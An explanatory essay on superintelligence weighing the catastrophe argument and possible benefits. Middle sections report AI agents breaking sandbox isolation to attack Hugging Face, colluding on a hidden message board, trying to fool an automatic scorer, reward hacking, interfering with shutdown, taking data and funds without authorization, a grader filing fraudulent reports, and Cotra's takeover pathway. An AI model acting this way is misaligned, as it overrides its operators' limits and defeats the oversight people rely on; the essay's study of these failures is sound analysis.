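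In 1996, Yudkowsky raised a general doubt about such schemes. He proposed what he called Algernon's Law, which states that any simple enhancement of the human mind is "a net evolutionary disadvantage". If a small change made people more intelligent without any drawback, it should already have evolved. Embryo selection avoids much of this objection because it only chooses among variants that people already carry, some of which are mildly harmful mutations that evolution hasn't yet removed. Evolution also favors traits that lead to more surviving children, and a trait that makes someone a better mathematician may not do that.

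Time is a bigger difficulty. A child born from a selected embryo in 2027 would probably not do important research before the 2050s, while AI systems have been improving from month to month. Genetic enhancement can therefore replace superintelligence only if people also hold back AI development.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, and suggest making people more intelligent as a way forward from there. The enhanced people would have a better chance of working out how to build a superintelligence safely, which Yudkowsky and Soares think present researchers are nowhere near able to do. They still accept that human thought is too limited for the most important problem, but they have changed their minds about what should come first. They now consider alignment the most important problem, and think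 people must solve it before building a superintelligence because it wouldn't be safe to ask a superintelligence to solve it for them.

The proposal relies on governments keeping up a halt for decades while the hardware needed to break it gets cheaper and the knowledge gets easier to obtain. Enhanced people could also disagree, join a company racing to build AI, or be wrong. But they would grow up among other people, with human emotions and a human pace of thought, so a mistake in making them would be much easier to notice and survive than one in making a superintelligence.

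### How much the argument supports

None of these remedies would match a superintelligence at everything. If "do as well" means matching it at everything, the fourth premise is true by definition and we learn very little from it. It is more useful to ask whether better tools, more researchers, narrow AI and perhaps enhanced people could together solve the gravest problems soon enough.

Whether human limits are a reason to build superintelligence depends on whose problems it would solve. Someone who will die of cancer within two years gains nothing from a cure that takes thirty, but humanity could wait thirty years for most cures and survive. Good's claim about survival would settle the matter if it were true, but it requires a danger that will soon destroy humanity, that people can't handle with any of the slower remedies, and that a superintelligence could handle in time. Neither Good nor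 anyone since has identified such a danger with much confidence.

Human limits are a good reason to want more problem-solving ability, whatever its source. They are a reason to prefer superintelligence to other sources only if its extra speed and power are worth the extra danger, and the argument from human limits gives no estimate of that danger.

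## Why might superintelligence cause a catastrophe?

A superintelligence could cause a catastrophe if its goals conflicted with human interests and people couldn't stop it. Bostrom argued this at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Yudkowsky and Soares made a much more confident case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument has four steps:

1. A system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal.
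2. Whatever the goal, it usually helps to keep running and to have more resources.
3. Training may give a system goals that its makers didn't intend.
4. A system far more capable than people could win a conflict with them.

A superintelligence could cause a catastrophe without being conscious or hating anyone. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a badly specified objective can produce dangerous behavior without malice.

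### Can a very intelligent machine have a foolish goal?

Bostrom calls the first step the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve things, which is useful for any purpose. For example, a chess program scores each position and searches for moves that lead to high scores. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same program searches just as skillfully for ways to lose.

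Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts and a machine learns them, it might not act on them. A con artist, for example, can understand that fraud is wrong and still commit it. Bostrom is replying to some philosophers who think a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is truly good and then pursue it.

The thesis is fairly easy to defend because it concerns only which combinations are possible, not which are likely. Companies try to build systems that do what people want rather than picking goals at random, so the danger depends on how often and how badly the companies fail.

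### Why would a machine resist being switched off?

The second step, instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different final goals share some intermediate goals. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping their present goals, thinking better, getting better technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to make paperclips could both benefit from more computers.

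A toy example shows why. Suppose a system can reach any of n outcomes if it keeps running, but only one, being off, if it doesn't. If its favorite is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 outcomes, then the share of goals that favor staying on is

n/(n + 1).

If a system's goal is picked at random from ten equally likely outcomes, and only one of them is being switched off, there is a 90% chance that the goal requires the system to stay on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version of this in 2021, but their theorem describes perfect planners with randomly chosen goals. A company that trains a system to accept shutdown is trying to make its goals far from random.

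Yann LeCun thinks people who fear a catastrophe confuse intelligence with instincts that animals evolved. In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI never had to compete for survival, so it has no drive to preserve itself or dominate others. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that a machine doesn't need such a drive to protect itself. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off. LeCun answered that this reason disappears once the coffee arrives, and that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

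Both sides agree that a system could try to preserve itself to achieve a goal, even without a survival instinct. They disagree about whether engineers can add safeguards that hold. Sienicki and Sienicki take a middle position. They argue that resources and continued operation can become useful to a system, but that whether it pursues them depends on how people built it and what constrains it.

Experiments from 2025 gave mixed evidence. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then examined the setup and found that the behavior disappeared when the instructions made clear that the shutdown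 took priority over the problems. The model had probably been trying to finish its work, as Russell's robot would, rather than to survive.

A case from December 2025 fits the part about resources better. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), researchers working on ROME, an AI agent linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorization.

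### How could training produce the wrong goals?

Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behavior scores well, rather than by writing its goals into it. Nobody can yet read those numbers and say what the system will pursue in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as growing an AI rather than building one, and this unpredictability is central to their argument.

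Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, and a taste for sugar helped because sweet food was rich in energy. Once people had the power to separate sweetness from energy, they invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste but provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to depart from its makers' wishes in a similar way, because its goals would have matched those wishes only in the circumstances of its training.

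A simpler failure happens when the score rewards the wrong behavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent from about ten years earlier that learned to play a boat-racing game. In an example of what researchers call reward hacking, it earned points by hitting the same targets over and over and never finished the race.

Impossible tasks make the problem worse. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a cheat escapes notice with probability q, and a cheat that the grader catches costs a penalty c. The average reward for cheating is then

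q − (1 − q)c.

An honest attempt at an impossible task gets no reward. Cheating therefore has a higher expected reward whenever q is greater than c/(1 + c), where q is the chance that a cheat goes undetected and c is the size of the penalty relative to the reward. If the penalty is as large as the reward, cheating is the better strategy when more than half of cheats go undetected. With no penalty, any chance of success is enough. Training reinforces whatever behavior is rewarded, so a system trained on many impossible tasks may learn to cheat more generally.

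Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that training should give AI systems good enough values. Developers can adjust every number in a network and test it in as many situations as they like, whereas neither evolution nor parents have had such control over human brains. Training data is also full of human values, so models should learn them easily.

This is a good reply to the analogy with evolution, which had no foresight and couldn't correct its mistakes. Today's models also usually do roughly what people ask, which would be surprising if training produced goals almost at random. But being able to adjust every number in a model helps little if developers don't know which ones to change. A system can also learn what people value without giving it priority over other things. Bostrom argues that a system with the wrong goals might behave well in tests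 because it understood that its makers would change it if it misbehaved. He calls it a "treacherous turn" when such a system starts misbehaving once it is strong enough to get away with it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. Each agent had to attack a piece of practice software and return a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but the agents got around both restrictions. Hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

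METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, gives the fullest account of what the agents were trying to do. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI reports that they obtained some private data and also gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

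Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the hidden code for any task. But after reading a published description of the test, they concluded that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained the code in the intended way, so they tried to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The version of the test that OpenAI used didn't include this check, so the effort gained them nothing.

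OpenAI gives a slightly different explanation, naming the search for solutions online as a primary cause. METR's explanation seems to fit the later stage of the attack better, because OpenAI also acknowledges that most of the agents already had the code by then. Both explanations rely on the reasoning that the agents wrote down before they acted, which may not always show why they acted.

OpenAI's account supports the argument about impossible tasks. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the training runs for the model most responsible, and that training had reinforced it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, gave a similar explanation in a September essay. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses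 four more rogue AI incidents*, quotes him explaining that when a scoring program misses a cheat, it still gives the reward, which makes further cheating more likely.

METR found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the research into cheating to be useful and tended to help their "peers". Of 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90% quickly took part. Readers of the forum LessWrong, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, picked out a passage about one of the exceptions, an agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

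The incident partly supports LeCun on self-preservation, because some agents showed no strong drive to survive. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt at the task, so that others could learn from the result, and several ended their runs early. But OpenAI also saw some agents stop working on their own tasks to collect access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group later, which is close to what Bostrom predicted about resources. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, which covers other problems at the company, Zvi likewise sees "early forms of instrumental convergence" in models that get around restrictions to finish their tasks.

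One commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), an essay by one of the investigators, suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description of the system's behavior. Perhaps the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and hiding information or influencing the evaluator happened to help. That may well be right, but it isn't very reassuring, because the second step of the argument only requires a system to behave in this way.

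### Other incidents and a model that OpenAI shelved

The July attack was the largest of many. By mid-October, OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a public page, according to Forlini. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had blocked its request. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet it had found online, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In October, OpenAI disclosed four incidents from June, three of which it had learned about only in August or September.

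Other companies' models have done similar things. Hindustan Times describes four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, including one in which a model attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of models trying to manipulate people to get results, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted a record 11.3 reported incidents a day in the month to August 7. Such counts are hard to interpret because they also rise when more people use agents or report what goes wrong.

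Newer models aren't consistently safer or less safe. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack, and better at staying within its authorized tasks. But its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse in safety tests. It was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

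In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and having it keep working when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness" but become worse at respecting limits. If the same training tends to produce both changes, making models more useful will keep creating this problem.

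The decision counts against the idea that companies will release anything they can sell. OpenAI's tests found the fault in time, and the company gave up a launch it had planned for October. But the tests could only find faults that the model showed during testing.

### Supervising a faster mind

If a person spent one minute on each message or file, reading 70,000 of them would take

70,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,170 hours,

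or 29 working weeks of 40 hours. The agents produced them in about five days, so keeping up would have taken about ten people reading at all hours. Many of the messages were in dense shorthand, and a minute might not have been enough.

The investigators couldn't read everything either. They had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work, and METR says they had to hand much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing.

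Reading a sample of a system's actions takes less work than reading them all, but it often misses plots that involve few suspicious actions. If people check a random 1% of actions and a plot involves ten suspicious ones, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 300 suspicious actions, the chance rises to 95%. The July attack was so large that it should have been easy to notice, provided that someone was looking and understood what they saw.

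The agents set up their message board on July 8, but OpenAI didn't investigate until a security alert prompted it to on July 19, 11 days later and three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported a break-in. Speed was only part of the reason for the delay. A team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using an earlier message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realize how important that discovery was. Better communication between people might have prevented the incident.

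Supervisors would have far less time to act with a superintelligence. A machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human could do more than a year's thinking during a one-hour meeting about whether to switch it off. Slowing it down wouldn't be enough if it also thinks better than people do. Supervisors could watch everything it does and still miss its plan, just as a beginner can see every move a chess grandmaster makes and still walk into a trap.

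People could insist on approving every important action, but a company that required fewer approvals would get more work out of its system. AI systems could also monitor each other. OpenAI now says that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", and it has put more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning.

Automatic monitors have faults too. In the case of the hospital data, the AI model that graded the agent's work didn't consistently treat the break-in as a problem. On October 6, according to Forlini, another of OpenAI's automatic graders tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. Monitors can still help if they make different mistakes from the systems they watch, or if people can check a monitor more easily than they can check everything it reads. The developer then has to show that the monitor is reliable.

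### Could a superintelligence win?

The fourth step is Bostrom's argument that the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for it to take complete control of the world. It could start without a body, by earning money, persuading or paying people to act for it, breaking into computers and designing new weapons, while hiding its intentions until it was ready.

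Yudkowsky and Soares tell one story of how superintelligence might cause a catastrophe, but they don't claim to know how it would actually happen. They compare facing a superintelligence to playing chess against the best program in the world. Nobody can predict the program's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but it's easy to predict that the program will win. The comparison depends on the real world being enough like chess. Chess players start with equal forces, while people facing a superintelligence would start with nearly all the factories, power stations and soldiers.

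*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) presents the usual argument for a decisive lead. Once AI systems do most AI research, whoever has the best system also improves fastest, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader can then use that lead to develop military technology that overwhelms everyone else's defenses. The paper distinguishes people who expect the winner to be a country or company that controls its AI from people who expect the AI to escape control, though the two groups mostly agree about the size of the advantage.

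The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this in 2008, doubts that one project could pull so far ahead of the rest of the world. Most progress comes from many small improvements, and these spread through trade, imitation and people changing jobs. Recent figures give him some support. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest estimate, a company six months ahead has a system that can handle tasks about

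2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

times as long as its rivals' systems can. That is a useful commercial lead, but nothing like enough to conquer the world. It would become much larger if the doubling time itself got shorter, and that is what believers in an intelligence explosion expect.

People could lose to many AI systems acting together, even if those systems had no single leader. The July agents were supposed to be working separately, and they came from more than one model, though Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. They still divided up the work and helped each other, but they also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. All of them came from one company and faced much the same test. Systems trained by rival companies for different purposes might have less reason to cooperate, and some might help people catch the others.

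A machine that killed everyone too early would destroy itself, because people run the power stations and chip factories that it depends on. This makes a sudden attack by an AI with no robots or factories much less plausible. It gives less protection against a patient system, which could wait until machines did most of that work, and businesses have their own reasons to automate it. (People could also lose their influence gradually in this way, without any attack.)

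### From a break-in to extinction

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation, thinks that the July incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the simpler cheating of six months earlier. In her account, agents might next set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and protect it from the systems meant to find it. They could then recruit newer models and gain control of the company's research. If governments and armies depended on those models by then, the agents could seize power. She thinks the best agents will probably be capable of the first stage within six months.

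Her "50%" is an impression of how far behavior has moved, not a probability of takeover. The later stages also require agents that are motivated to deceive humans, and Greenblatt reports that the July agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automatic scorer. Cotra thinks they could easily have deceived humans if they had been trying, but the third step leaves it uncertain whether future agents will try.

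Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described a less extreme danger. In September he warned that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar behavior could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. People have recovered from disasters on that scale before.

Extinction would require much more than a first failure. The harm would have to spread around the world, and every attempt to stop it would have to fail. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one of these stages doesn't establish the others. People live in many places and under very different conditions, so an account of extinction also has to explain why no group survives and rebuilds.

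The July incident shows that training can produce agents that knowingly break rules to get a better score, and that a leading company can fail to notice for days. It provides no evidence about those later stages. The agents were far from superintelligent, and OpenAI had deliberately tested them with weaker safeguards than it uses for its products. Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13, OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on July 19, and nobody died. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances.

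### How confident are Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares?

Bostrom calls existential catastrophe a "plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence, but he warns in the book's preface that many of its points are probably wrong. Much of the book is about ways to control a superintelligence or give it good values, which he would have little reason to discuss if he thought the problem hopeless.

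In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They don't think alignment is impossible in principle, but methods that work on weak systems might fail on a system that can overpower its makers. Engineers usually learn to build safe rockets by watching earlier ones explode, but after a failure with superintelligence, people would have no second attempt.

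The difference in confidence comes mostly from the third and fourth steps. Suppose that the first step is certain and that someone gives each of the other three a 90% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are. The chance of catastrophe is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%.

If a catastrophe requires three steps, and each has a 50% probability given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe is 12.5%. To reach 97%, each step needs a probability of about 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares could object that this calculation leaves out how many ways there are to fail, since a good outcome also depends on a series of things going right. That objection works only if the failures are largely independent. If most of them come from a single unsolved problem in training, one discovery could remove most of the danger.

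The evidence from 2026 makes the third step more likely than it looked in 2014, when Bostrom had no systems like these to examine. It doesn't justify 99%, because the same companies have trained models that usually follow instructions, and GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's own tests. The fourth step still rests almost entirely on reasoning about machines that nobody has built.

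Some people inside the companies take the danger very seriously without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% in a post quoted by Hindustan Times. He added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

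## What good could superintelligence do?

A superintelligence that did what people wanted could speed up medicine, slow aging, make most goods cheap and help prevent wars and pandemics. Bostrom has made claims like these since 2003, and Dario Amodei has put rough dates on some of them. By late 2026 AI systems had produced new mathematics and some promising biology, but most of the biology was still at the laboratory stage.

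### Medicine and longer life

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei bases his medical forecasts on the claim that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Examples include cheap genome sequencing and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms immune cells to attack cancer. He expects AI to make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because they seem to depend on talent. A small number of people make them, often repeatedly, and many started as projects that nobody thought promising.

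The repeated successes are weaker evidence than they look, because a scientist who makes one famous discovery attracts money, equipment and good students, which make a second discovery more likely.

A tenfold speed-up would fit 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress into five to ten years. Amodei doubts that anyone could fit a century into one year, because some experiments need the results of earlier ones. His forecasts cover the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, which he compares to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

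| Area | Amodei's forecast |
|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95% or more |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, though existing damage may be hard to reverse |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatments for most conditions |
| Lifespan | Doubled, to about 150 years |
| Health in the poorest countries | Perhaps half of the new benefits arrive |
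| Developing economies | Growth of 20% a year, as a "dream scenario" |

His cancer forecast goes beyond the trend he cites. He notes that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by about 87% in a century (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years.

The lifespan forecast is much bolder. Amodei calls it "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, though he acknowledges that most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, mainly in childhood. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. A treatment that halved this risk at every age would therefore give a 68-year-old the risk a 60-year-old has now and add only about eight years of life. Adding 75 years this way would take more than nine halvings, cutting the death rate at every age by a factor of over 600.

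Medicine would have to slow or reverse aging itself to get that far. Amodei points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and to turtles that live 200 years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) imagines therapies that regrow lost neurons and restore clogged arteries to a youthful state. No known law of biology rules this out, but nobody has done anything close to it in people.

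None of these forecasts has been tested yet, because they all count from the arrival of powerful AI. In 2024 Amodei thought that could happen as early as 2026. At Davos in January 2025, Gizmodo reported, he guessed that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still thought powerful AI was perhaps one or two years away. The systems of late 2026 fall short of his description, mainly because of their poor judgment about what is worth doing. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2027, the forecasts' deadlines would fall between 2032 and 2037.

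### What AI had discovered by late 2026

The mathematical results are the easiest to check. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many of them include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims and judge whether the theorem was worth proving.

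A larger claim followed in November. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which is still 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page. If mathematicians confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, this will be one of the most important proofs in the history of mathematics.

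Biological results are harder to verify, and the best-known one is in dispute. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic described a search of genetic databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents spent 21 hours on the search, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for one of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues found in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that each repeated unit is about 200 DNA letters long and that the array of repeats is highly active during infection.

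CRISPR was also first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA, which explains the excitement. But nobody knows what the new system does, and Anthropic hasn't shown that it can edit genes. The paper hadn't been through peer review when Scripps News reported on it in October.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same system for four years and had shared key findings with Claude while using it for code and manuscripts. He worried that this material had helped train later models, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on user transcripts and knew of no earlier publication. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work.

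Yoon and colleagues cite the agent's session records, which show it spotting the repeats by reading the DNA directly, but the records can't show what the model had learned in training. Whoever was first, if Anthropic's account is right, its agents needed less than a day to find something that a specialist group had also thought worth years of study.

A second result from Anthropic has stronger laboratory support. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped protein particles found by the thousands in human cells, and biologists have argued about their purpose since 1986. According to Qubit's Hungarian report *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), researchers used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein. They found some in bacteria and in viruses that infect bacteria. The team was able to purify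 protein from fifteen of the candidates, and seven of those formed vault-like particles.

The purpose of vaults is still unknown, and the work is a preprint. Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, wasn't surprised by the search results, because earlier research had hinted at them. He thought the experiments were the real advance. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and recently became an adviser to the project, said it was hard to tell how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money.

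Protein design is closer to medicine. A binder is a small protein that latches onto a chosen target, as many drugs do. Two Claude models designed binders for 15 targets and succeeded with 14, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*. Between 23% and 35% of the designs worked, depending on the model and the setup, while 10% to 15% is typical. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports success rates ranging from 90% for the easiest target to zero for the hardest. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins, which makes this result more trustworthy than most company claims. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds that physical testing still takes weeks, however quickly the software works.

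### From a discovery to a treatment

A protein that binds its target in a laboratory may still be poisonous, break down in the blood or fail to reach the right organ. Even if it has none of these problems, the target may not matter much for the disease. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

Rentosertib has got further than most AI-designed drugs. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs, and Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 milliliters more air on average than at the start, and the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. The result is encouraging, but the trial mainly tested safety, and groups that small can easily differ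 by chance.

Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate molecule. The trial was published more than four years after that. An AI that had designed the molecule instantly would have shortened the time from target to published trial by about a quarter. A drug normally needs a larger trial before approval.

Amodei's reply is that trials are slow mostly because the drugs barely work. The statistics support him. A standard rule for comparing a drug with a placebo is that each group needs about

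n = 16/d²

patients, where d is the size of the drug's effect in standard deviations. A weak drug with an effect of 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, but one with three times the effect needs only about 44. He thinks good drugs could get through the whole process in about a year, with many of them in trials at the same time.

Safety doesn't get easier to test in the same way. To be 95% sure that a fatal side effect occurs in fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers need to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case. Some side effects also take years to appear. Drugs against aging are the hardest to test directly, because researchers have to wait to see how long people live. Amodei hopes that researchers will find reliable signs of aging in the body that change much sooner.

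Bostrom accepts much of the objection for AI short of superintelligence. He doubts that such systems would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach many people.

HIV drugs give some idea of how long the second delay can last. Effective combinations became available in 1996. According to the World Health Organization, about 400,000 people in poor and middle-income countries were taking them at the end of 2003, out of roughly six million who needed them. Coverage didn't reach nearly half of those eligible until around 2010. Amodei forecasts that half of the new health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, which would require a faster rollout. A single-dose malaria vaccine would be much easier to deliver than daily pills for life, and he expects AI to find more treatments of this kind.

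### Abundance, and who would get it

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) describes cheap machines that could do almost all human work, including research. A human worker takes about twenty years to grow up. If factories could make machine workers in weeks, and those workers could build more factories, production could grow far faster. Bostrom and colleagues think growth rates might rise by several orders of magnitude. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30% it doubles in less than three years, and at 300% it quadruples every year.

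Growth like that would also require mines, power stations and building sites to expand at the same speed, and the supply of land wouldn't grow at all. Amodei's "dream scenario" of 20% annual growth in developing countries is more modest, but still twice what the fastest-growing East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000. Ten years of 20% growth would multiply it by about 6.2, to $12,400, close to China's level. Amodei says this would take five to ten years, but it would take all ten, or longer once population growth is included.

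The gains might also go mostly to a few people. If machines do nearly all the work, most income will go to whoever owns the machines, and workers will lose the bargaining power they have because employers need them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares podcast interviews with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio. Both men expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagreed about whether the gains would be concentrated and whether displaced workers would adjust without government help. They also disagreed about values, including whether a transition that benefits people on average justifies government action.

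Amodei expects competition to lower the price of new treatments, and voters in rich democracies to demand access to them. He finds inequality of wealth a harder problem. Fast growth would at least make wealth easier to share, since 1% of output in an economy ten times as large as today's would be worth as much as 10% is now. Politics would decide whether the owners gave up that 1%, and they would have less reason to fear a strike.

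### Would life still have a purpose?

Suppose everyone did get a share. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do in a "solved world", where technology can do practically everything and society is well run. Losing paid work is the smaller part of the problem, since people could exercise, learn or raise children instead. The larger part is that much of what people do in their free time would become unnecessary too, which Bostrom calls "deep redundancy". A pill might keep them fit, a machine might give them knowledge directly, and a robot might look after their children better than they could.

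He answers that people could still feel pleasure, and much more of it than now. Their experiences could be richer, with a deeper appreciation of art, nature or truth. They could also do things for their own sake, as a child plays without needing a result.

People could also adopt goals that require their own effort. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, in as few strokes as possible, so a machine that drops it in doesn't help. Such goals can also come from other people and from traditions. A machine might write a better wedding speech than the bride's brother, but she may want his, and a machine can't keep his promises for him.

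Bostrom's answer doesn't preserve every kind of purpose. A surgeon who values being needed would lose that if machines operated better, and getting better at golf is a poor substitute for saving lives. But the loss is hard to regret completely, because people needed the surgeon only because they were ill.

Amodei gives a simpler version of the same reply. He observes that hardly anyone is the best in the world at anything, and that few people mind. He thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships, and he worries more about how people would earn a living.

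Evidence from people without work is less encouraging. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The unemployed had far more free time but borrowed fewer library books, and many lost track of their days. They were also poor and anxious, and lived in a society that expected adults to work. None of those conditions would hold in a solved world, so Marienthal is better evidence about a badly managed transition than about the world that might follow.

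### War, pandemics and other dangers

Bostrom also expects a well-aligned superintelligence to make civilization safer. It could advise governments on the likely consequences of major decisions, help rivals avoid war, and counter new biological weapons.

The case that superintelligence could help prevent war is strongest for wars that come from misjudgment or mistrust. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational governments fight mainly because they misjudge each other's strength or can't rely on each other to keep a bargain. A superintelligence could estimate the outcome of a war more accurately and detect cheating on a treaty. Both sides would have to trust it, though, and a government is unlikely to trust an adviser that its rival built.

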